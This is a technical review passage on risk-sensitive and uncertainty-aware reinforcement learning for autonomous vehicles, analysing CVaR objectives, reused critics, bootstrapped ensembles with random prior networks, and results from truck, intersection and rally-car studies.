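If we lower the risk-neutral agent's α to 0.5 after training, its critic still predicts a return of 5 or −1 for action 1 in state 1, because the risk-neutral policy would gamble in state 2. CVaR(0.5) of that prediction is −1, which is worse than 0, so the agent chooses action 2 and receives a return of 0. It avoids state 2 because of a gamble that it would no longer take there.

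The gamble's CVaR falls below 1 once α drops below 0.75, and below 0 once α drops below 0.6. Between these thresholds both agents earn 1, and the shortcut fails only below 0.6. Bernhard and colleagues' value of 0.7 would be harmless here, but the thresholds depend on the payoffs. If action 2 in state 1 paid 0.8 instead of 0, the shortcut would also fail at 0.7, because the gamble's CVaR at that level is only about 0.71.

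Lowering α after training can make the agent too cautious, but it can also expose the agent to more risk than retraining would. Suppose action 2 in state 1 is itself a gamble that gives 3 or −0.5 with equal probability. At α = 0.5, the agent with the reused critic values it at −0.5, prefers it to −1, and gets −0.5 half the time. The retrained agent still gets 1 for certain.

The same mechanism could keep a car waiting at an intersection. The critic's value for waiting one more step is based on the assumption that the risk-neutral policy will then take the next reasonable gap. If the cautious rule leads the car to reject that gap too, the car waits again, based on the same assumption. This might explain another of Bernhard and colleagues' results, from their test of the Wang measure, which shifts probability towards bad outcomes and then averages over all outcomes. In every run with the platoon,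 the car using this measure failed to cross within the 14-second limit. They attributed this to conservative driving and did not investigate the reused critic as a possible cause.

Hoel and colleagues' own variance threshold has the same weakness. In state 1, the predicted return of action 1 has a variance of 9, so a threshold of σₐ = 2 would reject it, although the agent could still choose a safe action in state 2. This matters less for the truck, because its backup policy stops at the line. An unnecessary stop delays the truck, but it can set off again later and still take the better option.

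Bernhard and colleagues knew that their agent's decisions might be inconsistent over time, but accepted this so they could adapt α to the traffic. They did not train agents at α = 0.7 for comparison, so it is unknown how much they lost by changing α after training.

### Plans that look worse later

Retraining makes the return distribution match the policy, but CVaR of the total return remains time-inconsistent. A plan that is best at the start may no longer look best later, even if the agent has learned nothing unexpected.

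Adding a chance event to the example shows how this happens. Nine times in ten, the road is clear and the agent receives 10. One time in ten, it reaches state 2 and faces the same choice as before. With α = 0.1, the worst tenth of outcomes, as evaluated at the start, consists of the visits to state 2. Planning to gamble there is better, because it has a CVaR of 2, the average of 5 and −1, while planning to take the certain payoff has a CVaR of 1. But if the agent reaches state 2 and applies α = 0.1 again, the gamble is worth −1, so it takes the certain payoff instead.

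An agent can stick to its original plan if it adjusts α along the way. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, use the rule

α′ = α · ξ(s′)

where ξ(s′) is the factor by which the CVaR calculation raises or lowers the probability of the next state s′. The factor cannot exceed 1/α. Here CVaR(0.1) ignores the clear road and counts state 2 ten times as heavily as its probability, so α′ is 0.1 × 10 = 1 and the agent becomes risk-neutral on arrival. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) describes the same change from 0.1 to 1.0 in an example of its own. In longer problems the right sequence is hard to find, as *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) notes for financial trading.

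Another remedy is nested CVaR, which applies CVaR at each step to the next step's CVaR values. This is consistent over time, but *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) points out that it compounds the weight given to bad outcomes. If two events are equally likely at every step and α = 0.5, nested CVaR counts only the worse one. After ten steps, which is two seconds of driving for Bernhard and colleagues' car, it considers only one of the 1,024 possible sequences of events.

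The truck agents that Hoel and colleagues trained at a lower α do neither. They apply the same α to the full return distribution at every step. In the extended example, such an agent takes the certain 1 in state 2, and its CVaR(0.1) at the start is 1, although a CVaR(0.1) of 2 was possible. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) criticises earlier distributional methods for failing to optimise CVaR properly.

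For a vehicle, though, the original plan is probably not the one to keep. It requires the truck to stop accounting for risk once it is in a bad situation, because the trip is already among the worst tenth. A passenger would probably prefer the same caution at every moment, even if that lowered the CVaR for the whole trip.

### A worst-case check on every action

In *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving*, Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues (2021) also change α at run time, but a separate program checks every action before the car carries it out. Their simulated car crosses or merges at occluded intersections, and it raises, keeps or lowers its acceleration every 0.3 seconds.

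The program simulates the next 0.3 seconds under pessimistic assumptions. It assumes that each crossing lane has a hidden car at the nearest point out of view, driving at the maximum speed, and that the measured distances and speeds of visible vehicles are wrong by three standard deviations. It also assumes that visible cars on the crossing lanes accelerate to the maximum speed and that the vehicle ahead brakes to a halt. An action passes if the agent's car could still stop before the conflict zone or leave the intersection in time, with a small margin. Otherwise, an emergency manoeuvre replaces the action.

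The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and −1 for an action that fails the check, which also ends the training episode. It therefore learns to avoid emergency manoeuvres, which are uncomfortable because they change the acceleration abruptly. Kamran and colleagues measure this interference by summing the squared jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) of every emergency command and averaging the total over episodes.

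None of their policies collided in the 30 benchmark scenarios. Even a rule-based policy that always takes the fastest action that passes the check had no collisions, so the result is due to the check, not α. The simulator also made the check more reliable by cutting off measurement errors at three standard deviations, the largest error the check allows for. With normally distributed errors, about 0.3% of measurements would fall outside that range.

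In this system, α changes speed and comfort. Kamran and colleagues report that the distributional agent was 8 seconds faster on average than a DQN agent and needed 83% less interference than the rule-based policy. In the three combinations of sensor noise and driver cooperation they report in detail, the distributional agent at its most comfortable α crossed in 11.1 to 12.2 seconds, compared with 20.0 to 21.4 for the DQN and about 7.7 for the rule-based policy. Its interference was 72% to 88% below that of the rule-based policy. These figures somewhat favor the distributional agent, because Kamran and colleagues picked the best of ten values of α separately for each combination.

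The 8-second gap is also a poor measure of the effect of adjusting α. The DQN maximises the mean return, so it should be no more averse to risk than the distributional agent at α = 1. Yet it was the slowest policy, slower even than the distributional agent at low α. Something else in the training must account for much of the gap.

Whether Hoel and colleagues' counterexample applies depends on how the critic learned. Kamran and colleagues drew α at random at the start of each training episode and used it to choose actions throughout. However, they don't describe α as an input to the network, and their update rule selects the next action by its mean return. As described, the critic learns the risk-neutral distribution, so the counterexample applies. Drawing α at random still helps because it gives the critic experience of the situations that cautious driving leads to.

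The check limits the damage from a misleading critic. It doesn't use the return distribution, so as long as its assumptions hold, a bad action can waste time and reduce comfort but cannot cause a collision. But the check doesn't improve the agent's choice. If both actions in state 1 are safe, both pass, and the agent still gets 0 instead of 1. The check also doesn't protect against a car that exceeds the assumed maximum speed. Developers could assume a higher maximum, but the check would then override the agent more often.

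### One network for many levels of risk

A more direct fix is to give α to the network as an input and train it on many values. The critic then predicts a separate return distribution for each α, based on what an agent with that α would do next. In the two-state example, for action 1 in state 1, it would predict a guaranteed return of 1 at α = 0.5 and the gamble's return distribution at α = 1. A developer could change α at run time, and the prediction would change with it. *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2021) applied this idea to navigation, and *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for chatbots. However, the network has more to learn, and the quality of its predictions for each α is limited by how well it was trained near that value.

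*Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) addresses another mismatch between training and use. Existing agents train with one level of risk for a whole episode, but some then have to change it from moment to moment, for example as an obstacle gets closer. Zhang and colleagues instead draw new random weights for the quantiles at every decision during training. In use, their agent rates each action by whichever weighting, from a set of possible ones, gives that action the lowest value, so nobody has to choose α. They report fewer collisions and more completed tasks in simulation, including with a boat moving among obstacles and vortices.

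The counterexample also applies to the method of Zhang and colleagues, because its random weights approach equal weights as training goes on. They prove that the extra error from the weighting is at most 2γDΔₜ at step t, where D is the largest possible difference between returns and Δₜ is the size of the random deviations, which shrinks to zero. The bound is meant as reassurance that the weighting does not disrupt training, but the training leads to a risk-neutral critic. If the set contains a weighting that puts more than five-sixths on the bad half of the gamble in state 1, action 1 looks worse than 0 and the agent again leaves with nothing.

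Even with α as an input, one policy may not be able to choose the best action for every level of risk. Godbout and Durand study policies that see the current state and a running α, updated by the rule above, and always choose the same action for the same pair. In their small example with three possible actions, agents that start at α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same state with a running α of 0.5. The best action there is different for each agent, so no single policy of this kind can be right for all three. They advise developers to train a separate policy for each level of risk they need.

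The conflict in their example would disappear if the policy also received the initial α, so the result doesn't rule out every network that takes α as an input. The advice is still practical for a vehicle with only a few settings, because an agent like Hoel and colleagues' truck trains in about a day.

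## Cross traffic faster than anything in training

Lowering α and limiting the variance of returns both rely on the critic's learned return distribution, which may be wrong when a car approaches faster than any in training. Suppose a truck has learned that it can cross whenever the nearest car is 60 metres away. In training, every car took at least four seconds to cover that distance, but a car at 25 m/s takes only 2.4.

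Hoel and colleagues therefore trained another version of their truck agent in 2021, with ten critics instead of one. They then sped up the cross traffic to see whether disagreement between the critics would reveal that the agent was in a situation it hadn't been trained for.

### Ten critics, ten memories

The ten critics are neural networks of the same design, and in this version each predicts only the mean return of an action. Training repeats four steps:

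1. At the start of an episode, the program picks one critic at random. The truck takes whichever action that critic rates highest until the episode ends.
2. After every action, the program tosses a coin for each critic and stores the new experience in that critic's memory only if the coin lands heads.
3. Each critic draws a random batch from its own memory.
4. Each critic adjusts its weights to reduce its prediction error on that batch.

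The coin tosses imitate the bootstrap, a statistical method that resamples a data set to measure how much an estimate depends on the particular data. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) used bootstrapped critics to make an agent explore. The agent follows a different critic in each episode, so it tries different plans, and it learned faster on most Atari games. Hoel and colleagues keep this way of exploring but also use the critics' disagreement after training. The trained truck takes the action with the highest average prediction, but the backup policy takes over if the variance of the ten predictions for that action reaches a limit σₑ².

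Resampling makes critics disagree about rare experiences. If a single near miss is the only evidence that a situation is dangerous, each critic has an even chance of storing it. With ten critics, the chance that all or none of them store it is about 0.2%.

But resampling can't add variety that the data lacks. If every crossing with a car 60 metres away ended safely, any random half of those crossings will also contain only safe ones. All ten critics learn that 60 metres is enough, and since they share a design, they may all extend that rule to a car at 25 m/s and agree on a wrong answer.

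*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) makes this point with a standard decomposition of the error. If Qₖ is the prediction of critic k, Q̄ the average prediction and Q the true mean return, then

E[(Qₖ − Q)²] = Var(Qₖ) + (Q̄ − Q)²

Disagreement measures only the first term. If the true chance of a collision in situation A were 40% instead of the predicted 10%, the average squared error would be 36, but the disagreement would be zero.

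### A random network that never learns

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the problem on eleven data points. Ten had the value 0, and the rightmost had the value 5. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights fitted the points exactly and agreed almost everywhere. Bootstrapped networks disagreed widely to the right of the data, because some were trained without the rightmost point. Far to the left, where there was also no data, they all predicted almost exactly 0.

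Their remedy is to add a second network to each critic:

Qₖ(s, a) = fₖ(s, a) + β pₖ(s, a)

The network pₖ, called a randomised prior function, has random weights that never change. Training adjusts only fₖ, until the sum of the two networks fits the data. The factor β scales pₖ in this sum.

Suppose a familiar crossing has a value of 4, and the random networks of two critics contribute 3 and −2 there. The trainable networks learn to output 1 and 6, so both critics predict 4. For a car at 25 m/s, the random networks might contribute −4 and 5. The trainable networks have not learned to cancel these values, and if they still output about 1 and 6, the predictions become −3 and 11. This gap shows that the training data does not determine the prediction, not that the fast car is dangerous.

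For linear models with Gaussian noise, Osband and colleagues proved that a version of this procedure gives exact samples from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution of beliefs that follows from the prior and the data. The proof doesn't cover deep networks. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that no explicit theoretical or empirical evidence shows that the uncertainty estimates shrink as such an agent gathers data. The variance of the predictions for the truck's chosen actions did fall during training, which is a little evidence that the estimates shrink, but only in familiar traffic and for the actions the agent preferred.

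Some researchers use simpler ensembles that don't resample the data. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) varies only the starting weights and the training batches, and cites a finding that such ensembles usually estimate the uncertainty of predicted returns better than bootstrapped ones. In driving, *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) also relies on random starting weights, though it notes that resampling could strengthen the signal. *Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025) and Li and colleagues still resample. The eleven-point example shows that an ensemble without resampling can fail, but it doesn't show how often this happens in traffic, so developers have to test their ensemble on the situations that worry them.

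### A stopped car and a speeding one

Two studies from 2020 were the first to test the method with random prior networks in this way. In *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020) trained ten critics to drive a 16-metre truck on a one-way highway, among cars with desired speeds of 15 to 35 m/s. They measured the critics' disagreement by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the ten predictions divided by their mean. In familiar traffic it settled at around 0.01, so they set the limit at 0.02. The truck took the best action below the limit and braked hard only if every action was above it.

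In one test, a car had stopped in the truck's lane and slower traffic blocked the next lane. An ordinary DQN agent braked too late and crashed. The ensemble agent also rated keeping its speed highest at first, but the disagreement among its members exceeded the limit as soon as the stopped car came within sensor range, 200 metres away. The truck then braked as hard as it could, at 4 m/s², and stopped in time. Stopping from 25 m/s takes about 78 metres at that rate, but would have taken 312 metres with its gentler braking action, 1 m/s².

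In another test, a car approached from behind in the neighbouring lane at 55 m/s while the truck had reason to overtake a slow vehicle ahead. The DQN agent changed lanes and caused a collision. The ensemble agent also rated a lane change highest, but the coefficient for that action was above 0.025, over the limit of 0.02. It braked gently instead, an action with a coefficient of about 0.015, and overtook once the speeding car had passed. These two coefficients are fairly close. The separation was much clearer with oncoming vehicles, where the coefficient stayed above 0.2.

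In *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020) applied the method to an intersection and counted collisions. Cross traffic had desired speeds of 8 to 12 m/s in training and up to 20 m/s in the tests. In familiar traffic the coefficient averaged about 0.04 and stayed below 0.15 in 99% of cases, so they set the limit at 0.2, ten times the limit for the highway. This limit prevented most collisions with the faster cars.

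The limit also removed every collision from the 100 test episodes with familiar traffic. That is too few episodes to show that collisions had become very rare, since an agent with a true collision rate of 3% would still have about a one in twenty chance of completing all 100 without one. A collision that the agent had without the limit is more informative. The agent braked too late, and the disagreement rose sharply as it made this mistake. Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg explain that the critics seldom train on rare situations, so their trainable networks never adapt to the random networks in those situations.

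The coefficient of variation is unreliable when the mean return is close to zero or negative. A standard deviation of 0.5 gives a coefficient of 0.1 when the mean is 5, but a coefficient of 5 when the mean is 0.1. If the mean is −1, the coefficient is −0.5, which passes any positive limit under the rule as written. The 2021 study avoids both problems by using the variance, but a suitable limit then depends on the size of the rewards.

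### From 15 to 25 m/s

For the main test in 2021, Hoel and colleagues raised the maximum speed of the crossing cars step by step from 15 m/s, the highest in training, to 25 m/s. The truck started at 7 m/s close to the intersection, where nothing blocked its view, and could stop from that speed in about 8 metres.

The unobstructed start removes the hidden cars, but it doesn't exclude all aleatoric uncertainty as intended, because the agent still can't know whether a visible car will turn right or drive straight on. The higher maximum speed also leaves some cars within the training range. If desired speeds are still evenly spread from 10 m/s upwards, a third of the cars in the hardest test are in that range.

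With no limit on disagreement, collisions became much more common as the cars got faster. A strict limit reduced them to almost zero but caused more timeouts, episodes in which the truck had not crossed after 100 seconds. In one episode, a car approached from the east at 23 m/s, and the truck drove out in front of it and crashed when there was no limit but stopped when the limit was applied.

The ensemble thus detected that its predictions were unreliable, but it did not learn to cross in front of fast cars. As long as such cars keep arriving, the truck may wait at the line indefinitely. Waiting is acceptable in a simulator and may be acceptable for a while on a road, but a test that allows it is easier to pass than one that also requires the truck to get across. The timeouts would give developers a reason to add fast cars to the training.

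With σₑ = 2, the agent reliably recognised fast traffic only if the ensemble and β were both large enough. A small β produces too little spread between critics, but a large β makes it hard for the trainable networks to compensate for the random ones. Adding critics requires more computation.

At familiar speeds, Hoel and colleagues describe the effects of both settings as small. The crossing times suggest otherwise for β:

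| Ten critics, no limit on disagreement | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 3.0% | 29.4 s |
| β = 100 | 2.8% | 32.1 s |
| β = 300 | 1.5% | 38.0 s |
| β = 1,000 | 1.8% | 44.6 s |

The agent without random networks was the fastest and had the most collisions. Raising β from 300 to 1,000 slowed the truck by more than six seconds without making it safer. The number of critics had no consistent effect on collision rates at speeds seen in training, which were 3.0% with three critics, 1.5% with ten and 1.9% with thirty.

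Choosing β for a new task largely takes trial and error. Hoel and colleagues say that β should increase with the size of the rewards, but they used 300 for the truck at the intersection, where the return can't exceed 10, and only 50 on the highway, where returns could approach 100. The network design and input scaling probably matter too.

The test also covers only unfamiliar speeds, a favourable case because speed is one of the critics' inputs. Vehicle length is not an input, so a crossing lorry twice as long as any vehicle in training could produce the same inputs as a car, and the critics would agree as much as they do for a car. An icy road, on which the truck brakes badly, would not change the inputs at first either. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar situations, accordingly treats disagreement as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty and not as a comprehensive measure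 of abnormality.

### Both thresholds at once

The agent with ten critics estimates epistemic uncertainty but not the spread of returns. Hoel and colleagues' combined agent, Ensemble Quantile Networks, gives each of the ten critics the quantile outputs described earlier and adds a random network to those outputs as well. The backup policy takes over unless the variance of the average return distribution is below σₐ² and the variance of the ten mean returns is below σₑ².

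In the fast-traffic test, a strict σₑ again prevented collisions from rising with speed. At familiar speeds in dense traffic, the combined agent gave these results:

| Combined agent | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| σₐ = 2 | 0.5% | 38.4 s |
| σₐ = 1.5 | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| σₐ = 1 | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| σₐ = 1.5 and σₑ = 1 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

Tightening the aleatoric threshold from σₐ = 1.5 to 1 removes the remaining collisions but adds almost 24 seconds per crossing. Keeping it at 1.5 and using the epistemic threshold as well also removes them, and adds less than two seconds. The stricter aleatoric threshold stops the truck in every situation with a moderate spread of returns, and such situations are common in dense traffic. The epistemic threshold stops it only where the critics' estimates differ too much, which seems to include the few situations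 that still ended in a collision.

Such situations can remain unfamiliar to the agent after three million training steps. An episode lasts about 35 steps, so a memory of 500,000 steps holds about 14,000 episodes. A situation that arises once in 1,000 episodes appears in that memory only about 14 times, or about 7 times for each critic if the ten critics share it. By this rough calculation, an agent can have a stable policy and still have learned little about rare events, so convergence does not make the epistemic threshold redundant.

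Five seeds are enough to establish the difference in crossing time. The times of 48.9 and 71.1 seconds are 22 seconds apart, and their standard deviations across seeds are only 1.6 and 1.9 seconds. The epistemic threshold adds 1.7 seconds, which is about as large as the variation between seeds, so the exact size of this increase is uncertain.

The evidence on collisions is weaker, partly because all five agents drove the same 1,000 episodes. A rate of 0.3% means about 15 collisions in 5,000 runs, and the epistemic threshold removed them all. That is unlikely to be luck if the runs are independent, but the 15 collisions could come from just three episodes in which all five agents crashed. Addressing this would require new traffic situations rather than more seeds. The study also reports only one pair of thresholds and doesn't describe a separate set of episodes for choosing it, so the result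 may be somewhat optimistic.

The extra critics make training much slower. On a desktop computer, the DQN agent trained in 12 hours, the single quantile critic in 24, the ten ordinary critics in 72 and the combined agent in 96. With σₐ = 1, the single quantile critic also had no collisions and took 61.2 seconds per crossing. The combined agent takes four times as long to train, but it crosses about 12 seconds faster at the same observed collision rate and can also detect fast cars. Better use of parallel computing could narrow the training time gap.

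### Variance that neither threshold counts

The two conditions don't divide the total variance between them. The following figures are calculated for situations A and B from the first section and are not results from the study. The total variance is 36 in both, but the critics disagree only in B.

The combined agent averages the critics' quantiles before computing the variance, so the returns in B become 3.3 in the lowest 30% of quantiles and 10 in the rest. Their variance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 6.67² ≈ 9.3 instead of 28. The variance of the three means is still 8, so the two parts add up to 17.3, which is 18.7 less than the total variance of 36.

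*Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) computes the aleatoric part in the same way, but for the epistemic part it takes the variance across critics at each quantile and averages the results over all quantiles. In B, the critics' values are 10, 10 and −10 in the lowest 30% of quantiles, with a variance of 88.9, and they agree everywhere else. The average is 26.7, so the two parts add up to the total again.

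| | A, aleatoric | A, epistemic | B, aleatoric | B, epistemic | Sum in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law of total variance | 36 | 0 | 28 | 8 | 36 |
| *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* | 36 | 0 | 9.3 | 26.7 | 36 |
| Hoel and colleagues | 36 | 0 | 9.3 | 8 | 17.3 |

*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) restates the 2019 split as a decomposition of the ensemble's total variance. Hoel and colleagues in effect use that split's aleatoric term and the epistemic term from the law of total variance.

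This makes no difference to A or B at the thresholds used in the experiment, σₐ² = 2.25 and σₑ² = 1, because the truck stops in both. It can matter with looser limits. If σₐ² = 10 and σₑ² = 9, the truck crosses in B, although one critic in three predicts a 30% chance of a crash. With either of the other two splits, the truck would stop under the same limits.

Comparing means can also miss differences in predicted risk. Suppose one critic predicts a return of 8 with certainty and another predicts a 90% chance of +10 and a 10% chance of −10. Both means are 8, so the combined agent's epistemic variance is zero, even though only the second critic predicts a possible collision. Averaging the variance between critics across quantiles, as in the 2019 split, gives 9.

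Newer driving research uses measures that can detect this. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) still averages the quantiles to estimate aleatoric uncertainty, but takes the variance over only the lower tail. One of its measures of epistemic uncertainty is the Wasserstein distance between the critics' distributions, which in its simplest form is the average gap between their quantiles. For the two critics with equal means, the gap is 18 in the lowest tenth of quantiles and 2 in the rest, so the distance is 3.6.

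## A small rally car during training and after convergence

Hoel and colleagues judged their truck agents by how they drove after training. Collisions during training didn't matter because they happened in a simulator. A car that learns on real ground can break in any crash, and early in training its critics have little data for predicting crashes.

In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) trained a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car to drive off-road as fast as possible, with no other traffic. The car's reward at each step is its speed towards the next checkpoint. Driving at 3 m/s earns 3 if the car is heading straight for the checkpoint and 1.5 if it is heading 60 degrees off course. The car measures its own motion, gets the directions to the next two checkpoints from GPS, and chooses a steering command and a target speed.

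The paper's CVaR level is one minus the level used here, so its α = 0.9 means the worst tenth of returns, which is α = 0.1 here.

### A speed limit that the critics can raise

RACER uses an ensemble of distributional critics. Each critic assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible returns, and RACER averages these probabilities into a pooled distribution. To keep the critics from being confident about speeds the car has never tried, Stachowicz and Levine add a term to the training loss based on entropy, which measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability. The term lowers the entropy for actions within the car's current limits and raises it for the actions the car would take without those limits.

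Hoel and colleagues' random networks make critics disagree about unfamiliar actions, whereas the entropy term widens each critic's own distribution. Under the law of total variance, a wide distribution that all critics share counts as aleatoric, although here the width comes from missing data. The car is equally cautious in both cases, because a bad lower tail reduces CVaR whatever its cause. But a developer who split these critics' variance into aleatoric and epistemic parts could mistake a lack of data for randomness.

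The truck agents compared three actions and took the best. Steering and speed are continuous, so RACER trains a separate network, the actor, to output an action directly. Each update adjusts the actor's weights to raise the CVaR of the pooled distribution.

The last component limits the target speed. If the actor requests a speed a and the current limits are v⁻ and v⁺, the car receives the command

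η tanh((a − μ)/η) + μ, with η = (v⁺ − v⁻)/2 and μ = (v⁺ + v⁻)/2

With limits of 0 and 2 m/s, for example, an actor output of 1.2 m/s stays almost unchanged, while an output of 4 m/s becomes 1.995 m/s. If the upper limit rises to 4 m/s, the 1.2 m/s output becomes 1.24 m/s and the 4 m/s output becomes 3.52 m/s. A higher limit lets the car go faster where the actor already outputs high speeds and hardly changes its learned behavior at low speed.

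The upper limit starts low, and training adjusts it to raise CVaR. The limit rises when the critics confidently predict good returns at slightly higher speeds, and stays low when some of them assign a substantial probability to a rollover there, which lowers CVaR. The car keeps driving near the limit and collects data that can help determine whether those speeds are safe. In simulation, the limit rose slowly and levelled off towards the top of its range. It is an action bound like those in the first section, except that it changes during training with the critics' uncertainty.

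This design needs a region of actions that developers know to be safe from the start. Driving slowly is a good candidate on open ground, but a worse one halfway across an intersection, where a slow truck spends longer in the path of crossing cars. Stachowicz and Levine aim to reduce failures enough for the car to learn well. They don't claim to enforce a strict safety constraint, which they say a full-scale vehicle would need.

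### Twenty minutes on a figure-eight course

The real car practised on a figure-eight course for about 20 minutes. The baseline was the learning method from *FastRLAP* (Stachowicz, Shah and colleagues, 2023), an earlier system for teaching a small car to drive fast from camera images without human intervention. That method builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm that maximises the mean return plus a bonus for varied actions.

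| Real car | Failures | Failures above 2 m/s | Lap time | Final speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4 | 2 | 5.9 s | 2.92 m/s |
| RACER | 2 | 0 | 5.2 s | 3.32 m/s |

RACER's final speed was 14% higher. Stachowicz and Levine write that it cut failures by more than half, but on the real car the count fell by exactly half, from four to two. These counts are weak evidence, because if both methods failed at the same rate, RACER would still have two or fewer of the six failures about one time in three. The absence of failures above 2 m/s fits the design, since the limit kept the car slow while its critics were most uncertain.

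Most of the evidence comes from a simulated car driving towards randomly placed goals on flat and bumpy terrain. A failure there is a rollover, which ends the episode. The figures are averages over five runs of 250,000 steps, and the failure counts cover all of training.

| Simulated car | Failures, flat | Final speed, flat | Failures, bumpy | Final speed, bumpy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 | 5.87 m/s | 363 | 4.23 m/s |
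| SAC with a limit on the failure rate | 273 | 5.93 m/s | 315 | 4.24 m/s |
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 m/s | 100 | 4.59 m/s |
| RACER without its epistemic part | 122 | 6.10 m/s | 165 | 4.60 m/s |
| RACER without moving limits | 108 | 6.92 m/s | 152 | 4.67 m/s |

RACER had 76% fewer failures than SAC on flat ground and 72% fewer on bumpy ground. The last two rows are ablations, versions of the method with one component removed. About three quarters of the improvement over SAC remains without the explicit treatment of epistemic uncertainty, and about four fifths remains without the moving limits. The effects of these two components evidently overlap, and because no version lacks both, the table doesn't show how much the CVaR objective contributes on its own.

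It is a little surprising that so much of the benefit remains without the epistemic part. One possible reason is that incomplete learning widens the distribution of a single critic, as Bernhard and colleagues suspected it did in their agent.

However, a CVaR objective did not guarantee good results. Another agent in the comparison also maximised CVaR but modelled returns as a normal distribution. Its training was unstable, and it had 253 failures on flat ground at an average speed of only 2.33 m/s.

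Stachowicz and Levine also varied α. At α = 0.1, the car was faster and safer than at α = 1. At α = 0.05 and below, it became much slower, so α still needs tuning.

Developers can avoid most real crashes by training in a simulator first. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) did this for a small race car, randomly varying the simulated car's properties so that the policy would still work on the real one. It reports the first learned policy to beat both an expert human driver and the best model-based controller in this kind of racing. Moderate variation improved the policy, but too much made it worse. This approach requires a simulator that models the ground well enough, and Stachowicz and Levine trained on real terrain partly because off-road dynamics are hard to model by hand.

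### The worst thirty of three hundred

RACER applies CVaR to the pooled distribution, whereas Li and colleagues average the critics' separate CVaR values. A theorem in the RACER paper establishes which of the two is more cautious. For N critics with return distributions Zᵢ and pooled distribution Ẑ,

CVaR(Ẑ) ≤ (1/N) Σ CVaR(Zᵢ)

at any level α. Stachowicz and Levine call the difference between the two sides the ensemble CVaR gap.

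To see why the inequality holds, picture each of three critics' predictions as a stack of 100 cards, each showing one equally likely return. At α = 0.1, the right-hand side takes the worst ten cards from each stack and averages all thirty. The left-hand side shuffles the stacks together and takes the worst thirty of the 300. Ten cards from each stack are one possible choice of thirty, and no choice can have a lower average than the worst thirty. (The proof printed in the paper's appendix averages the random returns themselves instead of their distributions, which is a different operation, but the theorem is correct.)

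For situations A and B from the first section, pooling gives −10 in both, while averaging gives −10 in A and 3.3 in B. The gap is therefore 0 in A and about 13.3 in B. In B, the pessimistic critic's stack contains all thirty collisions, so pooling selects all thirty, while averaging selects only ten, along with twenty safe crossings.

The gap also depends on α. In B it is zero for α ≥ 0.3, because the worst 30 cards in the pessimist's stack already include every collision. At α = 1 it is zero for any ensemble, because the mean of a pooled distribution is the average of the means. A risk-neutral agent therefore acts on the average prediction, however much its critics' predictions differ.

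A second theorem shows that the gap is at most the average distance between the tail of the pooled distribution and each critic's tail, measured by the Wasserstein distance from the last section. In B, the three distances are 20, 20 and 0, which average 13.3, so the gap equals the bound. The gap was also close to the bound for most of the random distributions in the paper's tests.

But a gap of zero doesn't prove that the critics agree. The appendix gives a counterexample, illustrated here with numbers. One critic predicts 10 or 5 with equal chance, and another predicts 10 or −5 with equal chance. At α = 0.5, their CVaR values are 5 and −5, which average 0. The pooled CVaR is also 0, so the gap is zero even though the critics' predictions for the worse half of outcomes differ by 10.

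Shortly before the car rolled over in one simulation, only one critic's predictions reflected the danger. The mean of the pooled distribution remained high, but its CVaR had already fallen sharply.

However, pooling makes situations A and B indistinguishable to RACER's actor. They have the same pooled distribution, so their pooled CVaR is equal at every α, and the actor avoids both. The gap would distinguish them, but the paper uses it only to analyse the method. A developer who saw the car slow down could not tell from the actor's objective whether to collect more data or accept the lower speed.

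*SENTINEL* (Eriksson, Basu and colleagues, 2021) separates the two kinds of risk by applying a risk measure twice, first to the returns within each critic and then to the resulting values across critics. With three critics, a level of 1/3 in the across-critic step selects the lowest value. If the within-critic step is risk-neutral, A is worth 8 and B 4, so the truck from the first section, for which waiting is worth 5, would cross in A and wait in B. A developer who is more worried about randomness can lower the level within critics instead.

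They tested this on a simulated five-lane highway with ten other vehicles, using four critics and α = 0.25. Over runs of 100,000 steps, the risk-neutral version of their ensemble crashed 617 times on average, and a version that averaged the critics' CVaR values crashed 646 times. Applying CVaR both within and across critics reduced the number to 341. In this experiment, caution about returns reduced crashes only when combined with caution about disagreement between the critics.

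### When risk-sensitive and risk-neutral agents choose alike

If an agent trains in a deterministic world until its critics have no epistemic uncertainty left, each action has one possible return, and every critic puts all its probability on that value. Averaging only the worst outcomes then gives the same result as averaging all of them, so CVaR equals the mean at every α. Risk-sensitive and risk-neutral agents therefore rank the actions identically and, apart from ties, drive the same way.

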